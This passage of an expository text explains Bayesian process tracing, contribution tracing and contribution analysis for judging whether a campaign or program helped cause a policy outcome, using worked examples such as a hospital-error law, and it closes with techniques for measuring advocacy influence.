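| The group's wording is in the bill | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.83 |
| The wording is absent | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| The group met the sponsor | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| There was no meeting | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.03 |

For the first row, the prior odds of 0.25 times 20 give posterior odds of 5, which is a probability of 5/6.

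The wording is a smoking-gun test, so finding it strengthens the hypothesis far more than not finding it weakens it. The reverse is true of the meeting, which is a hoop test. Both results are less final than Van Evera's labels suggest. Failing the hoop test still leaves the hypothesis with a 3% chance of being true, because she allowed that one influential group in twenty might never meet the sponsor. *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of the online textbook Integrated Inferences, explains updating in terms of how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, how unique it is to that hypothesis, and what the researcher already knew. Hoop tests rely on consistency and smoking-gun tests on uniqueness.

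If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she can multiply their ratios. Finding both raises the probability to 0.89. If she finds the meeting but not the wording, the probability is 0.195, almost unchanged from its starting value.

Someone who starts from a prior of 0.05 would reach a posterior of only 0.51 after finding the wording, while someone who starts from 0.5 would reach 0.95. The evaluator should therefore report the likelihood ratio as well as the posterior, so that a skeptical funder can apply it to their own prior.

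A posterior of 0.83 means there is an 83% probability that the contribution claim is true, not that the group deserves 83% of the credit. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne's early attempt to combine the two methods, aims to increase confidence that an intervention had an impact, not to measure that impact.

### Decibels

Multiplying a long list of ratios is awkward, so Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman convert them to decibels, the unit of loudness:

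**decibels = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)**

A ratio of 1 becomes 0 decibels, and every tenfold increase adds 10. The evaluator can then add decibels instead of multiplying ratios. In the hospital case, the prior is −6 decibels, the wording adds 13 and the meeting adds 2. The total of 9 decibels corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89, as before.

A smoking gun might be worth about 30 decibels on their scale, and ordinary supporting evidence 3 to 7. Their example of a smoking gun, also from "Silver Blaze", is some lame sheep on which the trainer had presumably practiced with his knife. They give this evidence 30 decibels.

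The comparison with sound is supposed to help people agree on what the numbers mean, and Fairfield offers sound files for calibration. But the comparison could also mislead them, because a sound that is 30 decibels louder seems roughly eight times as loud, while evidence worth 30 decibels multiplies the odds by 1,000.

### Contribution tracing

Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, turned this reasoning into a procedure for evaluators, which they called *contribution tracing*. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, divides it into three steps:

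1. Develop a theory detailed enough to test, such as "the committee took its definition from the group's briefing".
2. Design the data collection around evidence that would greatly strengthen or weaken the theory, instead of collecting whatever is available and interpreting it later.
3. Estimate how probable each piece of evidence is if the theory is true and if it is false, and update.

Befani thinks most theory-based evaluators do only the first of the three steps. While teaching the method, she also found that people tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns, which helped convince her that evaluators needed the formula.

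Evaluators can describe their confidence with phrases such as "highly confident" or "barely more confident than not" instead of supplying exact probabilities. Each phrase stands for a range of probabilities, and a specialist can do the calculation. This makes the method easier to use, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

The published case is a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. Oxfam had already evaluated its contribution to the campaign using process tracing. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, a paper on process tracing for evaluators, describes that evaluation as one of the method's early uses in international development. Befani and Stedman-Bryce reworked the evaluation in Bayesian form, using a symbolic "contribution trial" of the contribution claim.

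They argue that contribution tracing reduces confirmation bias. That is plausible if evaluators set the probabilities before they look at the evidence, because someone who has written down 0.6 for the sponsor meeting can't later present it as strong evidence. But the Ghana case only weakly supports the claim, because Stedman-Bryce had carried out the original evaluation and already knew the evidence.

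Befani tells commissioners that the procedure shouldn't cost much more than an ordinary case study, but that it is hard to learn and few evaluators know it. It also depends on detailed documents, some of them confidential, so the people being evaluated must trust the evaluator enough to share them.

### Hypotheses that cannot both be true

The form of Bayes' rule that process tracers use requires a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) challenged the claim that Bayesian process tracing lets researchers fully engage with rival explanations, and concluded that the method in its current state "introduces more bias than it corrects for".

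In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied that causes can work together even though hypotheses must exclude each other. If the suspects in a murder are Adam and Bertrand, the hypotheses can be "Adam alone", "Bertrand alone" and "Adam and Bertrand together", and only one of these can be true. In the hospital case, the hypotheses "the scandal was enough by itself" and "the law needed both the scandal and the campaign" also exclude each other.

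Zaks accepted this point and said that her own earlier work had missed the distinction. But when she then tried the method on the murder, the result alarmed her. The case had three pieces of evidence: a witness thought she had seen Adam's car near the scene, a receipt placed Bertrand at a distant restaurant half an hour before the body was found, and Bertrand had left a voicemail asking the victim to come to a nearby office. Zaks gave the three hypotheses equal priors and estimated the probability of each piece of evidence under each one.

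| Hypothesis | Car | Receipt | Voicemail | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.077 |
| Bertrand alone | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| Bertrand lured the victim and Adam killed him | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.922 |

The calculation made her 92% certain of a conspiracy between two men whom no evidence connected to each other.

Much of that certainty comes from the priors. The conspiracy and "Adam alone" differ only in how well they predict the voicemail, which favors the conspiracy by 12 to 1. Equal priors treated a specific plot between two people as being as likely at the outset as a murder by one person. If the conspiracy had been given a prior of 2%, with the rest split evenly between the other two hypotheses, its final probability would have been about 33%. So the example mostly shows that equal priors are a poor choice when some hypotheses are less plausible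 to begin with. But Zaks had no background information and was following the method's advice, so an ordinary user could easily make the same mistake. The calculation also left out the possibility of a third suspect.

Her other questions are harder to answer. She asks how a researcher can know that the list of combinations is complete, and what to do when the probability of some evidence depends on a detail that the hypothesis leaves open, such as whether Bertrand had lent someone his credit card to create an alibi.

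The same difficulty affects the 0.02 in the hospital example, because "the group had no influence" covers many possible explanations. Suppose that, if the group had no influence, there is a 10% chance that the committee was copying from a foreign health agency, and that copying would produce the same wording half the time. The probability of the wording without influence is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.068. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 6, and the posterior from 0.83 to 0.60.

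Stating the hypotheses carefully also can't make up for evidence that doesn't distinguish between them. The group's wording is about as likely to appear in the bill if the law needed the campaign as if it needed only the scandal, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is close to 1.

### Who decides how strong the evidence is

López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show how much the result can depend on who chooses the numbers. In their invented example, a researcher wants to know whether an authoritarian leader came to power because elites helped him or because institutions were too weak to stop him. Of her twelve observations, eight are ordinary evidence that elites helped him, one is a secret memo setting out the elites' plan, and three favor weak institutions.

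The researcher gives ordinary evidence a likelihood ratio of 5 and the memo 50. Multiplying everything gives the *Bayes factor*, the likelihood ratio for the whole body of evidence:

**5⁸ × 50 × (1/5)³ = 156,250**

A colleague agrees about which side each observation favors, but thinks ordinary evidence deserves only 1.5 and the memo 2:

**1.5⁸ × 2 × (1/1.5)³ ≈ 15**

If both start from even odds, the researcher ends up more than 99.999% sure that elites were responsible, and the colleague ends up 94% sure. Both favor the same explanation, but the researcher's odds on it are ten thousand times the colleague's.

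Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, concede that the probabilities "cannot be unambiguously specified". They still think the numbers are useful for locating exactly where two scholars disagree and for training people's intuition. This claim is much more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that the method measures the strength of a case.

A 2025 reanalysis of research on climate politics, by advocates of the Bayesian approach, is a good example of this use. It first reviewed 56 relevant articles published since 2015 in two leading journals. Only 10 tried to weigh rival explanations against concrete evidence. Three of the 10 dismissed the rivals almost immediately, and none assessed which explanation made the evidence more probable.

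They then reexamined two studies that had seriously considered rival explanations. Aklin and Mildenberger had argued that domestic politics explains climate policy better than countries' fear that others will free-ride, and three pieces of their evidence largely supported this argument. Vormedal and colleagues had studied why big oil companies came out in favor of carbon prices. The companies might have backed a mild policy to head off a harsher one, or they might have expected a carbon price to give their natural gas an advantage over coal.

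| Evidence | Decibels | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, from earlier research | 6 | Hedging |
| European companies ask for a carbon price in 2015 and mention their growing share of gas | 4 | Advantage |
| Exxon and Chevron urge President Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement | 3 | Advantage |
| Four companies back a US carbon tax that would replace regulations and shield them from lawsuits | 12 | Hedging |
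| Companies tell investors they expect a shift from coal to gas | 7 | Advantage |

The evidence adds up to 14 decibels for advantage and 12 for hedging, a net 2 decibels for advantage. With the prior included, hedging is still favored by 4 decibels, or odds of about 2.5 to 1. Vormedal and colleagues had concluded that hedging was unlikely.

This reversal is fragile. Advantage would come out slightly ahead with even prior odds, or if a reader thought the tax plan was worth 6 decibels instead of 12. A more robust finding is that the evidence was too weak to settle the question either way. Going through the evidence piece by piece also turned up a sourcing error. The original study implied that a letter from Exxon had mentioned a boost for gas, but the reanalysts couldn't find this in the sources the study cited.

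### Counting the evidence

López and colleagues' alternative is to stop judging how strong each observation is and count how many favor each side. They imagine a pool of all the observations a researcher could have made, and write θ for the share that favors the working hypothesis. They assume that θ is above one half if the working hypothesis is right, and one half or less if the rival is. For a given θ, the probability that nine of twelve observations favor the working hypothesis is

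**220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³**

where 220 is the number of ways to choose nine items out of twelve.

Neither hypothesis gives an exact value for θ. For the main hypothesis, averaging this probability over every value above one half gives 0.147. The calculation for the rival has two versions. The *worst-case* version uses the value most favorable to the rival, exactly one half, and gives 220 / 4,096, or 0.0537. The *uniform-weights* version averages over all values up to one half and gives 0.0071. Dividing 0.147 by each of these produces Bayes factors of 2.73 and 20.67.

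It is possible to derive the averages without calculus. Scatter thirteen points at random between 0 and 1. Let one of them be θ and the other twelve be observations, each of which favors the working hypothesis if it falls below θ. Nine of the twelve favor it exactly when θ is the tenth-lowest point. In that case, θ is below one half only if at least ten of the thirteen points are, which is as likely as getting ten or more heads in thirteen tosses of a fair coin. Of the 8,192 possible sequences of tosses, 378 have that many heads and 7,814 don't, so the uniform-weights Bayes factor is

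**7,814 / 378 ≈ 20.67**

For the worst case, we need the 0.147 itself. Since θ is equally likely to have any of the thirteen ranks, the overall chance of nine out of twelve is 1/13. A share of 7,814/8,192 of that chance comes from values of θ above one half. Those values make up only half the range, so the average over them is twice as large:

**2 × (1/13) × (7,814 / 8,192) ≈ 0.147**

López and colleagues propose setting the rival aside if the uniform-weights figure is at least 20 and the worst-case figure is above 1. Nine out of twelve only just qualifies, with a uniform-weights figure of 20.67. Moving one observation to the other side would lower that figure to about 6.5. It would also drop to 20 if the researcher's search had been 1% more likely to find an observation favoring her own hypothesis than one favoring the rival. Despite the word "range", 20.67 isn't an upper limit. Other reasonable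 ways of weighting the values of θ give 7.35 or 28.08, and extreme ones can make the figure arbitrarily high.

López and Bowers (2025), in *Experimental reasoning in process tracing*, earlier used counts to calculate a *p-value*, the probability of finding evidence at least this favorable if the rival hypothesis were true. For two interviews that both support the working hypothesis, they imagine an urn holding those two items and three that fit the rival. The chance of drawing both supporting items in two draws is 1 in 10. This measures how surprising the interviews would be under the rival, but not how well the working hypothesis predicts them, so a Bayes factor is more informative.

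Counting observations avoids the argument over whether ordinary evidence should get a 5 or a 1.5, but it ignores how strong each observation is. An aide's vague memory counts as much as a misprint copied from the briefing. A failed hoop test, such as finding the group's definition in a draft older than its briefing, counts as only one observation against the claim, so the score might still be nine to three in its favor.

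López and colleagues recalculated published studies, including one in which Pavone and Stiansen argued that Norwegian policymakers had reformed social benefits to avoid a court review. The evidence included a letter that explicitly gave this as the reason. By the researchers' count, seven observations favored this explanation and four didn't, which gives Bayes factors of only 0.83 and 4.16. The study passes the test if the letter counts as ten observations, or even five. But someone has to choose that number, which again requires judging how strong the evidence is.

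The assumption about the pool is also doubtful, because a true explanation doesn't have to leave most of the evidence. If a clerk quietly copied four people's definition into a bill, an evaluator might find one email about it and hundreds of documents about the newspaper scandal. She could also improve her score by splitting one long interview into five observations, even though this adds no new information.

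### Evidence from the same source

Both kinds of calculation give wrong results when pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose three committee aides all remember the briefing as important, and the evaluator gives each recollection a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 27, which raises a prior of 0.2 to a posterior of 0.87. If the second and third aides are only repeating what the first told them, the correct ratio for all three recollections together is 3, and the posterior is 0.43.

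To avoid this, she should ask how probable each new piece of evidence is *given what she has already found*. Once she has heard the first aide, the other two would probably give the same account whether or not the briefing mattered, so their ratios are close to 1. She can only make this adjustment if she knows about the lunch, and she may not.

López and colleagues calculated how dependence between observations weakens the evidence from their count of nine out of twelve. A correlation of just 0.02 between every pair of observations lowers the uniform-weights Bayes factor from 20.67 to 13.78, and a correlation of 0.30 lowers it to 2.21. Dependence also makes lopsided counts more common by chance. When the pool of evidence is evenly split, nine or more of twelve observations will favor the working hypothesis 7.3% of the time if they are independent, and 29.3% of the time if the correlation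 is 0.30.

Correlations of that size seem quite likely in campaign evaluations, where a few people who know each other supply most of the interviews and many of the documents. An evaluator can reduce the resulting error by assigning a single likelihood ratio to all evidence from the same people, such as the World Bank's staff interviews and project files.

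## Contribution analysis and whether it tests rival explanations

Evaluators who can judge how strong a document is as evidence still have to decide which documents to look for and when to stop looking. *Contribution analysis* is a routine for making those decisions. It ends in a written argument, usually called the *contribution story*, about whether and how an intervention helped cause an outcome. Patton's complaint that evaluators will almost never find "no contribution" would also apply to this routine if it leads them to gather support for a claim instead of testing it.

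### From monitoring data to causal claims

In 1999 Mayne suggested that managers turn their existing monitoring data into a "performance story", with little new data collection. Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire (2011) trace two later versions of the idea in *Contribution Analysis Applied*. In 2001 Mayne condensed nine elements into six steps. He still thought experiments were the best way to establish attribution, and claimed only that his method could show a "plausible association" between a program and its results. By 2011 he was recommending it for complex programs that experiments could not test, and thought evaluators could use it to infer causes with reasonable confidence.

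Mayne's claims for contribution analysis grew more than its procedure changed between 2001 and 2011. He added a step at the start and another at the end, merged two in the middle, and wrote much fuller instructions. In 2001, though, he had described the aim as presenting "the best case possible" for attribution with the available evidence, which means arguing for one side.

For the first decade, hardly anyone but Mayne published on contribution analysis. Nielsen and Lemire found one exception in the journals, a 2007 article about monitoring in Fiji. Interest grew after a European Evaluation Society conference in 2010, and in 2012 Mayne edited a special issue of the journal *Evaluation* in which other evaluators proposed tools for applying the method.

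### The steps

The table gives the steps in their 2019 form, applied to the hospital case. The details of each step come mostly from Befani and Mayne.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What she might have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set out the cause–effect question | Decides what to ask, how confident she needs to be, and whether work on this scale could plausibly have had the effect | "Did the briefing help the committee finish the bill?" |
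| 2. Develop the theory of change | Writes down the pathways, their assumptions and risks, and the part other influences may have played | A chain from briefing to law, with the scandal noted beside it |
| 3. Gather existing evidence | Collects monitoring data, past evaluations and research | The group's log of meetings and the published drafts |
| 4. Assemble the claim and the challenges to it | Writes the contribution story so far and marks its weak links | A draft claim, with no evidence yet that the clerk used the briefing |
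| 5. Seek additional evidence | Collects new data on the weak links and the other influences | The clerk's emails |
| 6. Revise and strengthen the claim | Rewrites the story and judges how well the evidence supports it | A claim that the emails have strengthened or undermined |

The seventh item on Mayne's list is to return to step 4 if necessary. In Befani and Mayne's version, an evaluator whose evidence is still weak after step 6 goes back to step 5. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (Giel Ton et al., 2026) keeps the six steps and groups them into theory building and theory testing.

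Going back for more evidence is sensible, but it can also produce a false finding. Suppose the group had no influence, but each round of interviews has a 20% chance of turning up somebody who credits the briefing. An evaluator who repeats the interviews until she finds such a person has a 67% chance of finding one within five rounds. To avoid this, she has to count the rounds in which nobody credited the briefing as evidence against the claim.

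The routine also takes a lot of work. Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, who had been using it for five years, warned in 2012 that they couldn't promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. The choice of links in step 4 therefore matters, because the others will get little scrutiny. According to TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing*, the evaluator should decide how much confidence she needs based on how people will use the findings. For example, a funder deciding whether to renew a grant should want the most scrutiny on the links that connect the group to the law.

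### Tables for evidence and for rivals

Delahais and Toulemonde's *evidence analysis table* has a row for each piece of evidence about each link. Here is a simplified one for two links in the hospital case.

| Link | Evidence | Confirms or refutes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee took its definition from the briefing | Drafts from before and after the briefing | Confirms | Strong |
| The committee took its definition from the briefing | Interview with the group's analyst | Confirms | Weak |
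| The missing definition was holding up the bill | Interviews with three committee members | Confirms | Medium |
| The missing definition was holding up the bill | Minutes in which the chair blames a crowded calendar | Refutes | Medium |

Someone writing a narrative could easily leave out the chair's remark. The table shows it next to the interviews it contradicts, so a reader can see that the second link is more doubtful than the first.

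The last column is less helpful because "strong" can mean either that a source is trustworthy or that the evidence helps rule out other explanations. In the template that Nielsen and Lemire adapted from the original, registry data count as strong, interviews with four stakeholders as medium, and an interview with one stakeholder as weak. These ratings seem to measure how trustworthy the source is. But an official register showing that the group met the bill's sponsor is entirely trustworthy and still only a hoop test, since the sponsor met a lot of people. The evaluator needs to record how likely she would have been to find the evidence if the link were false.

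Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal's *Relevant Explanation Finder*, also from 2012, is a similar table for outside influences. The evaluator gives each influence a row and records whether it competes with the program as an explanation or worked alongside it, what traces it should have left, and how much influence it seems to have had. A team that tried a modified version on a health program in primary schools found it useful but wanted simpler criteria.

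If she classifies the newspaper scandal as a supporting condition before she has evidence that it was one, she dismisses the strongest rival explanation without testing it.

### Forest research in the Congo Basin

In 2017 Delahais and Toulemonde published a full application. They had evaluated whether two research centers, the Center for International Forestry Research (CIFOR) and the French agricultural research center CIRAD, had contributed to sustainable forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. According to a summary by Rogers, they interviewed stakeholders and built a theory of change with five pathways:

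- **Framing:** the centers proposed concepts for understanding the region's forest problems and raised the profile of those problems.
- **Data:** they supplied figures specific to a country or region.
- **Solutions:** they tried out new practices in local projects.
- **Capacity:** they trained and supported the people who designed forestry activities.
- **Operationalization:** they gave guidance for management plans, and trained people who sometimes went on to become consultants or work for timber companies.

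The evaluators combined contribution analysis with process tracing and realist evaluation. They tried to rule out alternative explanations and looked for "signature" traces, the kind of evidence Scriven had recommended.

Splitting the claim into five pathways makes it easier to test, because each has its own rival explanations. For the data pathway, a timber company's plan that uses tree-growth figures from the centers' own plots might be distinctive evidence of their influence. Influence through framing is much harder to test, since donors and environmental groups were promoting sustainable forestry at the same time and could have introduced the same vocabulary. Other rival explanations apply to the outcome as a whole. If companies wrote management plans because a law or a foreign buyer required them, the centers may have improved the plans without causing companies to write them.

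Accounts of the result differ. FTA, a research program that CIFOR led, reported in its *Infographic* that the changes "could not have occurred without the contributions of both institutions". Rogers more cautiously describes the article as discussing whether *some* of the contributions could be called necessary. Her version is easier to believe. It is already hard to show that the centers were a needed part of what happened, and the program's version also implies that nobody else would have collected the data or trained the foresters over twenty years.

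Delahais and Toulemonde also proposed strengthening the contribution story by having experts review it. Expert review is a good way to find rival explanations the evaluators have missed, which are the main gap in any argument by elimination. However, independent experts are hard to find. According to the program's theory, the centers trained some of the region's consultants and timber company staff, so many of the people best qualified to judge the story may owe part of their careers to the centers. Reviewers would be more useful if they listed possible causes themselves before reading the evaluators' conclusion.

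### Why it may only confirm

Contribution analysis usually starts from a theory in which the program works. Befani and Mayne acknowledge that the method doesn't specify how to collect data or explicitly address the types and strength of evidence. An evaluator could therefore follow every step and support every link with only "straw in the wind" evidence, which is too weak to confirm the link or rule out rival explanations.

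Mayne's 2011 account sets a very low minimum for claiming a contribution. As Dybdal and colleagues describe it, he allowed three levels of contribution story. The lowest, which he called minimalist, needs only a theory of change and evidence that the program delivered its expected outputs. At that level, the hospital group could claim a contribution with a convincing theory of change and evidence that it had printed its briefings. The higher levels require evidence about the program's immediate results, or about its later outcomes and the assumptions behind them.

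Mayne's method of inferring causes also has a gap. In a paper published after his death, he distinguished a *cause-effect assumption*, such as "the briefing led the committee to adopt this definition", from the causal link assumptions, which are the conditions this step needs. Evaluators were to confirm the link assumptions and use them to infer cause and effect. But all these conditions can hold without the cause having operated. The clerk may have had time to read the briefing and no better source, yet never opened it and written a similar definition himself.

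The most serious problem is how contribution analysis treats outside influences. Befani and Mayne's conditions for inferring causality require the evaluator either to show that another influence was insignificant or to add it to the theory as part of a larger causal package. Either way, the evaluator still credits the program with a contribution. This fits the "limited role" that Mayne gave external causes in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, but it doesn't tell a funder whether something else was enough to produce the outcome.

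Vaessen and Raimondo applied contribution analysis to UNESCO's prizes in 2012 and concluded that it was not yet a rigorous method of impact evaluation.

### How its defenders reply

Mayne's 2019 article partly responded to concerns raised in published reviews. He argued that robust theories of change protect against bias, and that stakeholders' opinions about a program's contribution are not central to the claim.

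The reply about opinions is a good one, because people are bad at assigning credit. But agreement still plays a part at an earlier stage. Mayne's 2008 brief, reproduced in On Think Tanks' *Contribution analysis by John Mayne*, includes among its grounds for inferring causality that "at least some of the key players" agree with the theory's assumptions. Those players may well include the people running the program.

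The reply about bias is weaker. A robust theory in Mayne's sense contains more claims that could turn out false, which helps if the evaluator tries to disprove them, but having such a theory doesn't ensure that she will. The managers of the Bangladesh nutrition project found its theory plausible enough to run a whole program on it.

Defenders can also point out that the method includes looking for rival explanations. Step 4 covers challenges to the claim, and BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes the method as including "ruling out, where warranted, alternative explanations". An evaluator can do this thoroughly or hardly at all, depending on what she thinks is warranted.

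The 2026 guidance contains a better safeguard. In a blog post about it, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommends first working out how the change happened, then how the intervention contributed. An evaluator who works out how the hospital law passed before asking how the small group contributed is less likely to credit the group with influence it didn't have.

The same post, however, says contribution analysis differs from other approaches because evaluators don't treat the initial theory as a hypothesis to test. They move back and forth between theory, evidence and alternative explanations until the theory becomes an "explanation of change". That is a reasonable way to arrive at an explanation, but the final version, like any revised theory, still needs a separate test.

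### Adding process tracing

Befani and Mayne used process tracing in steps 5 and 6 of contribution analysis to test rival explanations. In their invented example, a program trains teachers to support girls better, and two years later the girls' test scores have risen. Meanwhile, a local garment factory has closed, which may have given girls more time to study.

The evaluator starts with hoop tests, which either explanation can fail. If the training raised the scores, many teachers must have received it, and the girls should rate their teachers as neutral or better. If the factory's closure raised the scores, the factory must have employed many girls, and they must have gained free time rather than taken other work. If the training explanation fails, the evaluation might end there.

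For a smoking gun, the evaluator traces a detailed chain from what the trainers taught, through what teachers did differently, to how the girls responded. Befani and Mayne argue that a long chain is strong evidence because all its links are unlikely to appear together by chance. This is true only if the links are independent. Suppose there are five, each with an 80% chance of appearing if the training worked and a 30% chance if it didn't. If they are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole chain is

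**(0.8 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 135**

But better teaching probably interests girls and raises their scores whatever caused the teaching to improve. If the last three links are equally likely either way, only the first two count:

**(0.8 / 0.3)² ≈ 7**

The evaluator should therefore spend most of her effort testing whether the training changed how teachers teach. Finding teachers using a classroom exercise that appears only in the training manual would be stronger evidence of this than the enthusiasm of a hundred pupils.

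In the example, the evidence rules out neither explanation. A new finding then shows that one part of the training, about the opportunities that education opens up, worked only because the girls had time to absorb it after the factory closed. The closure therefore becomes part of the program's causal package instead of a separate explanation. This revision is legitimate, and it is useful to anyone copying the program, because girls who still work in a factory may gain less from it.

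The procedure ends by comparing the full revised theory with all the alternatives. Befani and Mayne call this a doubly decisive test, but by their own account it is more a synthesis of what the evaluator already knows than an exercise in collecting data. It works only if the evaluator's list includes every plausible cause, and they accept that evaluators won't always get that far.

Other evaluators have also tried combining contribution analysis with other methods. Itad's *CDC Brief contribution analysis and Bayesian Updating* (2019) explores adding Bayesian updating to contribution analysis to assess how well CDC, the British development finance institution, draws in private investors. That year, Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère also drew on process tracing for ten tests to increase confidence in a contribution claim.

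### What makes an application a test

Contribution analysis allows an evaluator to test a claim but doesn't oblige her to. A finished application counts as a test if a reader can find the following in it:

1. A result that would have made the evaluator drop the claim, written down before she collected new evidence in step 5.
2. At least one rival explanation, with its own expected traces, and signs that she looked for them as hard as she looked for the program's.
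3. For each disputed link, some evidence that would have been unlikely if that rival explanation were true.
4. A record of each change to the theory, and new evidence collected after the last one.

The second item is the easiest to fake, because an evaluator can list a dozen "other factors" and treat every one as something that helped the program rather than as a rival explanation. A contribution analysis without these features can still be useful to managers, for instance by showing them which part of their plan has the least support, but it shouldn't persuade a funder that the program made a difference.

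### Proposed quality standards

Nielsen and Lemire's 2026 review includes a tentative set of quality standards, drawn largely from existing ones for realist evaluation. They quote another evaluator's suspicion that some contribution analysis is contribution analysis only in name. Their standards cover eight areas:

- **Purpose:** the method suits the evaluation and its questions.
- **Causation:** the evaluators apply generative, configurational and probabilistic principles.
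- **Theory of change:** it is robust, draws on social science, and identifies the main outside influences and alternative explanations. The evaluators justify their choice of links to test, and refine the theory as a result of the analysis.
- **Design:** the evaluators justify their design, and describe and follow the method's steps.
- **Data:** they come from several methods and sources, both qualitative and quantitative.
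- **Informants:** they are relevant and able to supply what the analysis needs.
- **Analysis:** the evaluators systematically and transparently test hypotheses about key links, outside influences and alternative explanations.
- **Reporting:** the report explains the steps and the main concepts.

The standard on analysis would rule out the minimalist contribution story, and evaluators who followed it carefully would come much closer to a real test. But none of the standards requires them to say in advance what would count against the claim or how strong the evidence must be. The UK Evaluation Society's *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) could help with the strength of evidence, since it offers eight criteria for judging evidence about causes in a single case.

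Two of the proposals could also do some harm. One expects evaluators to refine the theory, which leaves little room for finding that it was simply wrong. The other omits counterfactual reasoning from its list of causal principles, so an evaluation could meet every standard without considering whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Nielsen and Lemire say that leading practitioners would still have to work out the standards in detail. That would be a good time to require evaluators to write down, before step 5, what would refute the claim.

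## Techniques for measuring influence on policy

Even when an evaluator has written down what would refute a claim, the evidence is hard to collect in a political campaign. Advocates change their plans whenever the politics change. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, point out that a legislator who champions the advocates' cause may lose office, or a news report may suddenly give a hopeless bill a chance. The previous year's theory of change then no longer describes the campaign. Opponents change their plans too, often in private. Most of the time, nothing visible happens. Morariu and Brennan (2009), in *Effective Advocacy Evaluation*, note that a big win may take 20 years, so a funder who checks in year 12 will see meetings and briefings whether the campaign is close to winning or making no progress.

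Most advocacy groups don't try to measure their influence. Morariu and Brennan cite a survey of 211 groups in which only 25% had evaluated their advocacy and 17% had ever worked with an outside evaluator. Since about 2005, though, a few American foundations have paid for techniques quick enough to use during a campaign.

### Interviews, ratings and debriefs

*Bellwether interviews* test whether an issue has reached influential people who follow politics closely. According to Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, at least half of the interviewees should have no special connection to the issue, and none should know beforehand which issue the evaluator is studying. If they knew, some would mention it out of politeness. The evaluator first asks which three issues are at the top of the policy agenda, and only later asks how familiar the interviewees are with the policy being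 studied, who is pushing for it, and how likely it is to pass within five years. For example, if a third of them bring up hospital errors unprompted, that issue has probably reached the agenda.

The Harvard Family Research Project developed the bellwether technique to evaluate a foundation's ten-year effort to bring universal preschool to California. It interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008. Such interviews can show that people have noticed an issue, but not why. Californians voted down a ballot measure for universal preschool in June 2006, and a bellwether could have learned about the issue from that campaign instead of from the foundation's grantees. The samples are also small. If 10 of 40 people name an issue one year and 15 of 40 name it three years later, the rise could easily be due to chance.

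For *policymaker ratings*, at least three to five advocates score each legislator from 1 to 4 on both support for the policy and influence over it. They also score their own confidence in these ratings. Evaluators had found that counting bills, co-sponsors and votes was inadequate, and advocates already knew where most legislators stood. If the advocates repeat the ratings every year, they can reveal a change in support long before a vote.

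One weakness is that advocates score the results of their own campaign. Another is that the lowest support score, 1, covers both legislators who have done nothing and those who oppose the policy. Suppose four of ten legislators move from 2 to 3 and the other six stay at 1. The average rises from 1.4 to 1.8, even if three of those six have gone from ignoring the bill to organizing against it. Negative scores for opposition would fix this, and someone outside the campaign could rate a sample of legislators to check the advocates' scores.

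An *intense-period debrief* is a group discussion or interview with advocates, held soon after a busy period in their campaign. The consultancy Innovation Network developed the method while evaluating a coalition for US immigration reform. In the spring of 2006, a compromise in the Senate and mass demonstrations left the coalition's leaders no time for interviews, and the evaluators missed much of what happened between the coalition and policymakers. They began holding debriefs after each busy period to ask what had set it off, who decided how to respond, and what happened in private. Debriefs capture details that people would soon forget, but only from the advocates' side. People in a group discussion may also settle on a single version of events, so it is safer to interview them separately first.

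### Outcomes, texts and networks

*Outcome harvesting*, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed, suits campaigns whose goals keep changing, because the evaluator doesn't start from a plan. She questions staff and searches their reports to find things that people outside the organization did differently, such as "in May the committee added a definition of a serious error". For each change, she records how the organization says it contributed. She then asks outsiders who know the events whether the account is accurate, a step called *substantiation*.

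Staff supply most of these statements, so the harvest will mostly contain successes. An outsider who doesn't know where the definition came from can also confirm that the committee added it. Substantiation is more convincing if the evaluator chooses the outsiders herself, asks them what happened before showing them the group's version, and reports how many disagreed with it.

An evaluator can look for a group's influence without interviewing anyone by comparing successive drafts of a policy with the group's proposals, much as in the World Bank case. The comparison can reveal a defeat that isn't apparent from the vote. In 2013 North Carolina passed a law on charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, with about 80% support in both chambers. *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues, 2015) describes how much weaker the bill had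 become by then. The proposed independent board to oversee the schools had become advisory, and teacher-licensing requirements were to be relaxed rather than abolished. Comparing drafts doesn't show who weakened the bill, and it can't detect influence that didn't change the text, such as getting a hearing moved forward.

In *network mapping*, the evaluator asks people in a policy field whom they deal with and how closely, then draws the connections. A later map can show whether a group has gained contacts on the committee. Those contacts don't prove influence, since the hospitals' lobbyists may see the chair every week and still lose. A funder who pays groups to meet will also find new connections between them. Missing replies do more damage than in an ordinary survey because each connection involves two people. If 30% of people reply, both sides will have described the relationship in only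 about 9% of pairs.

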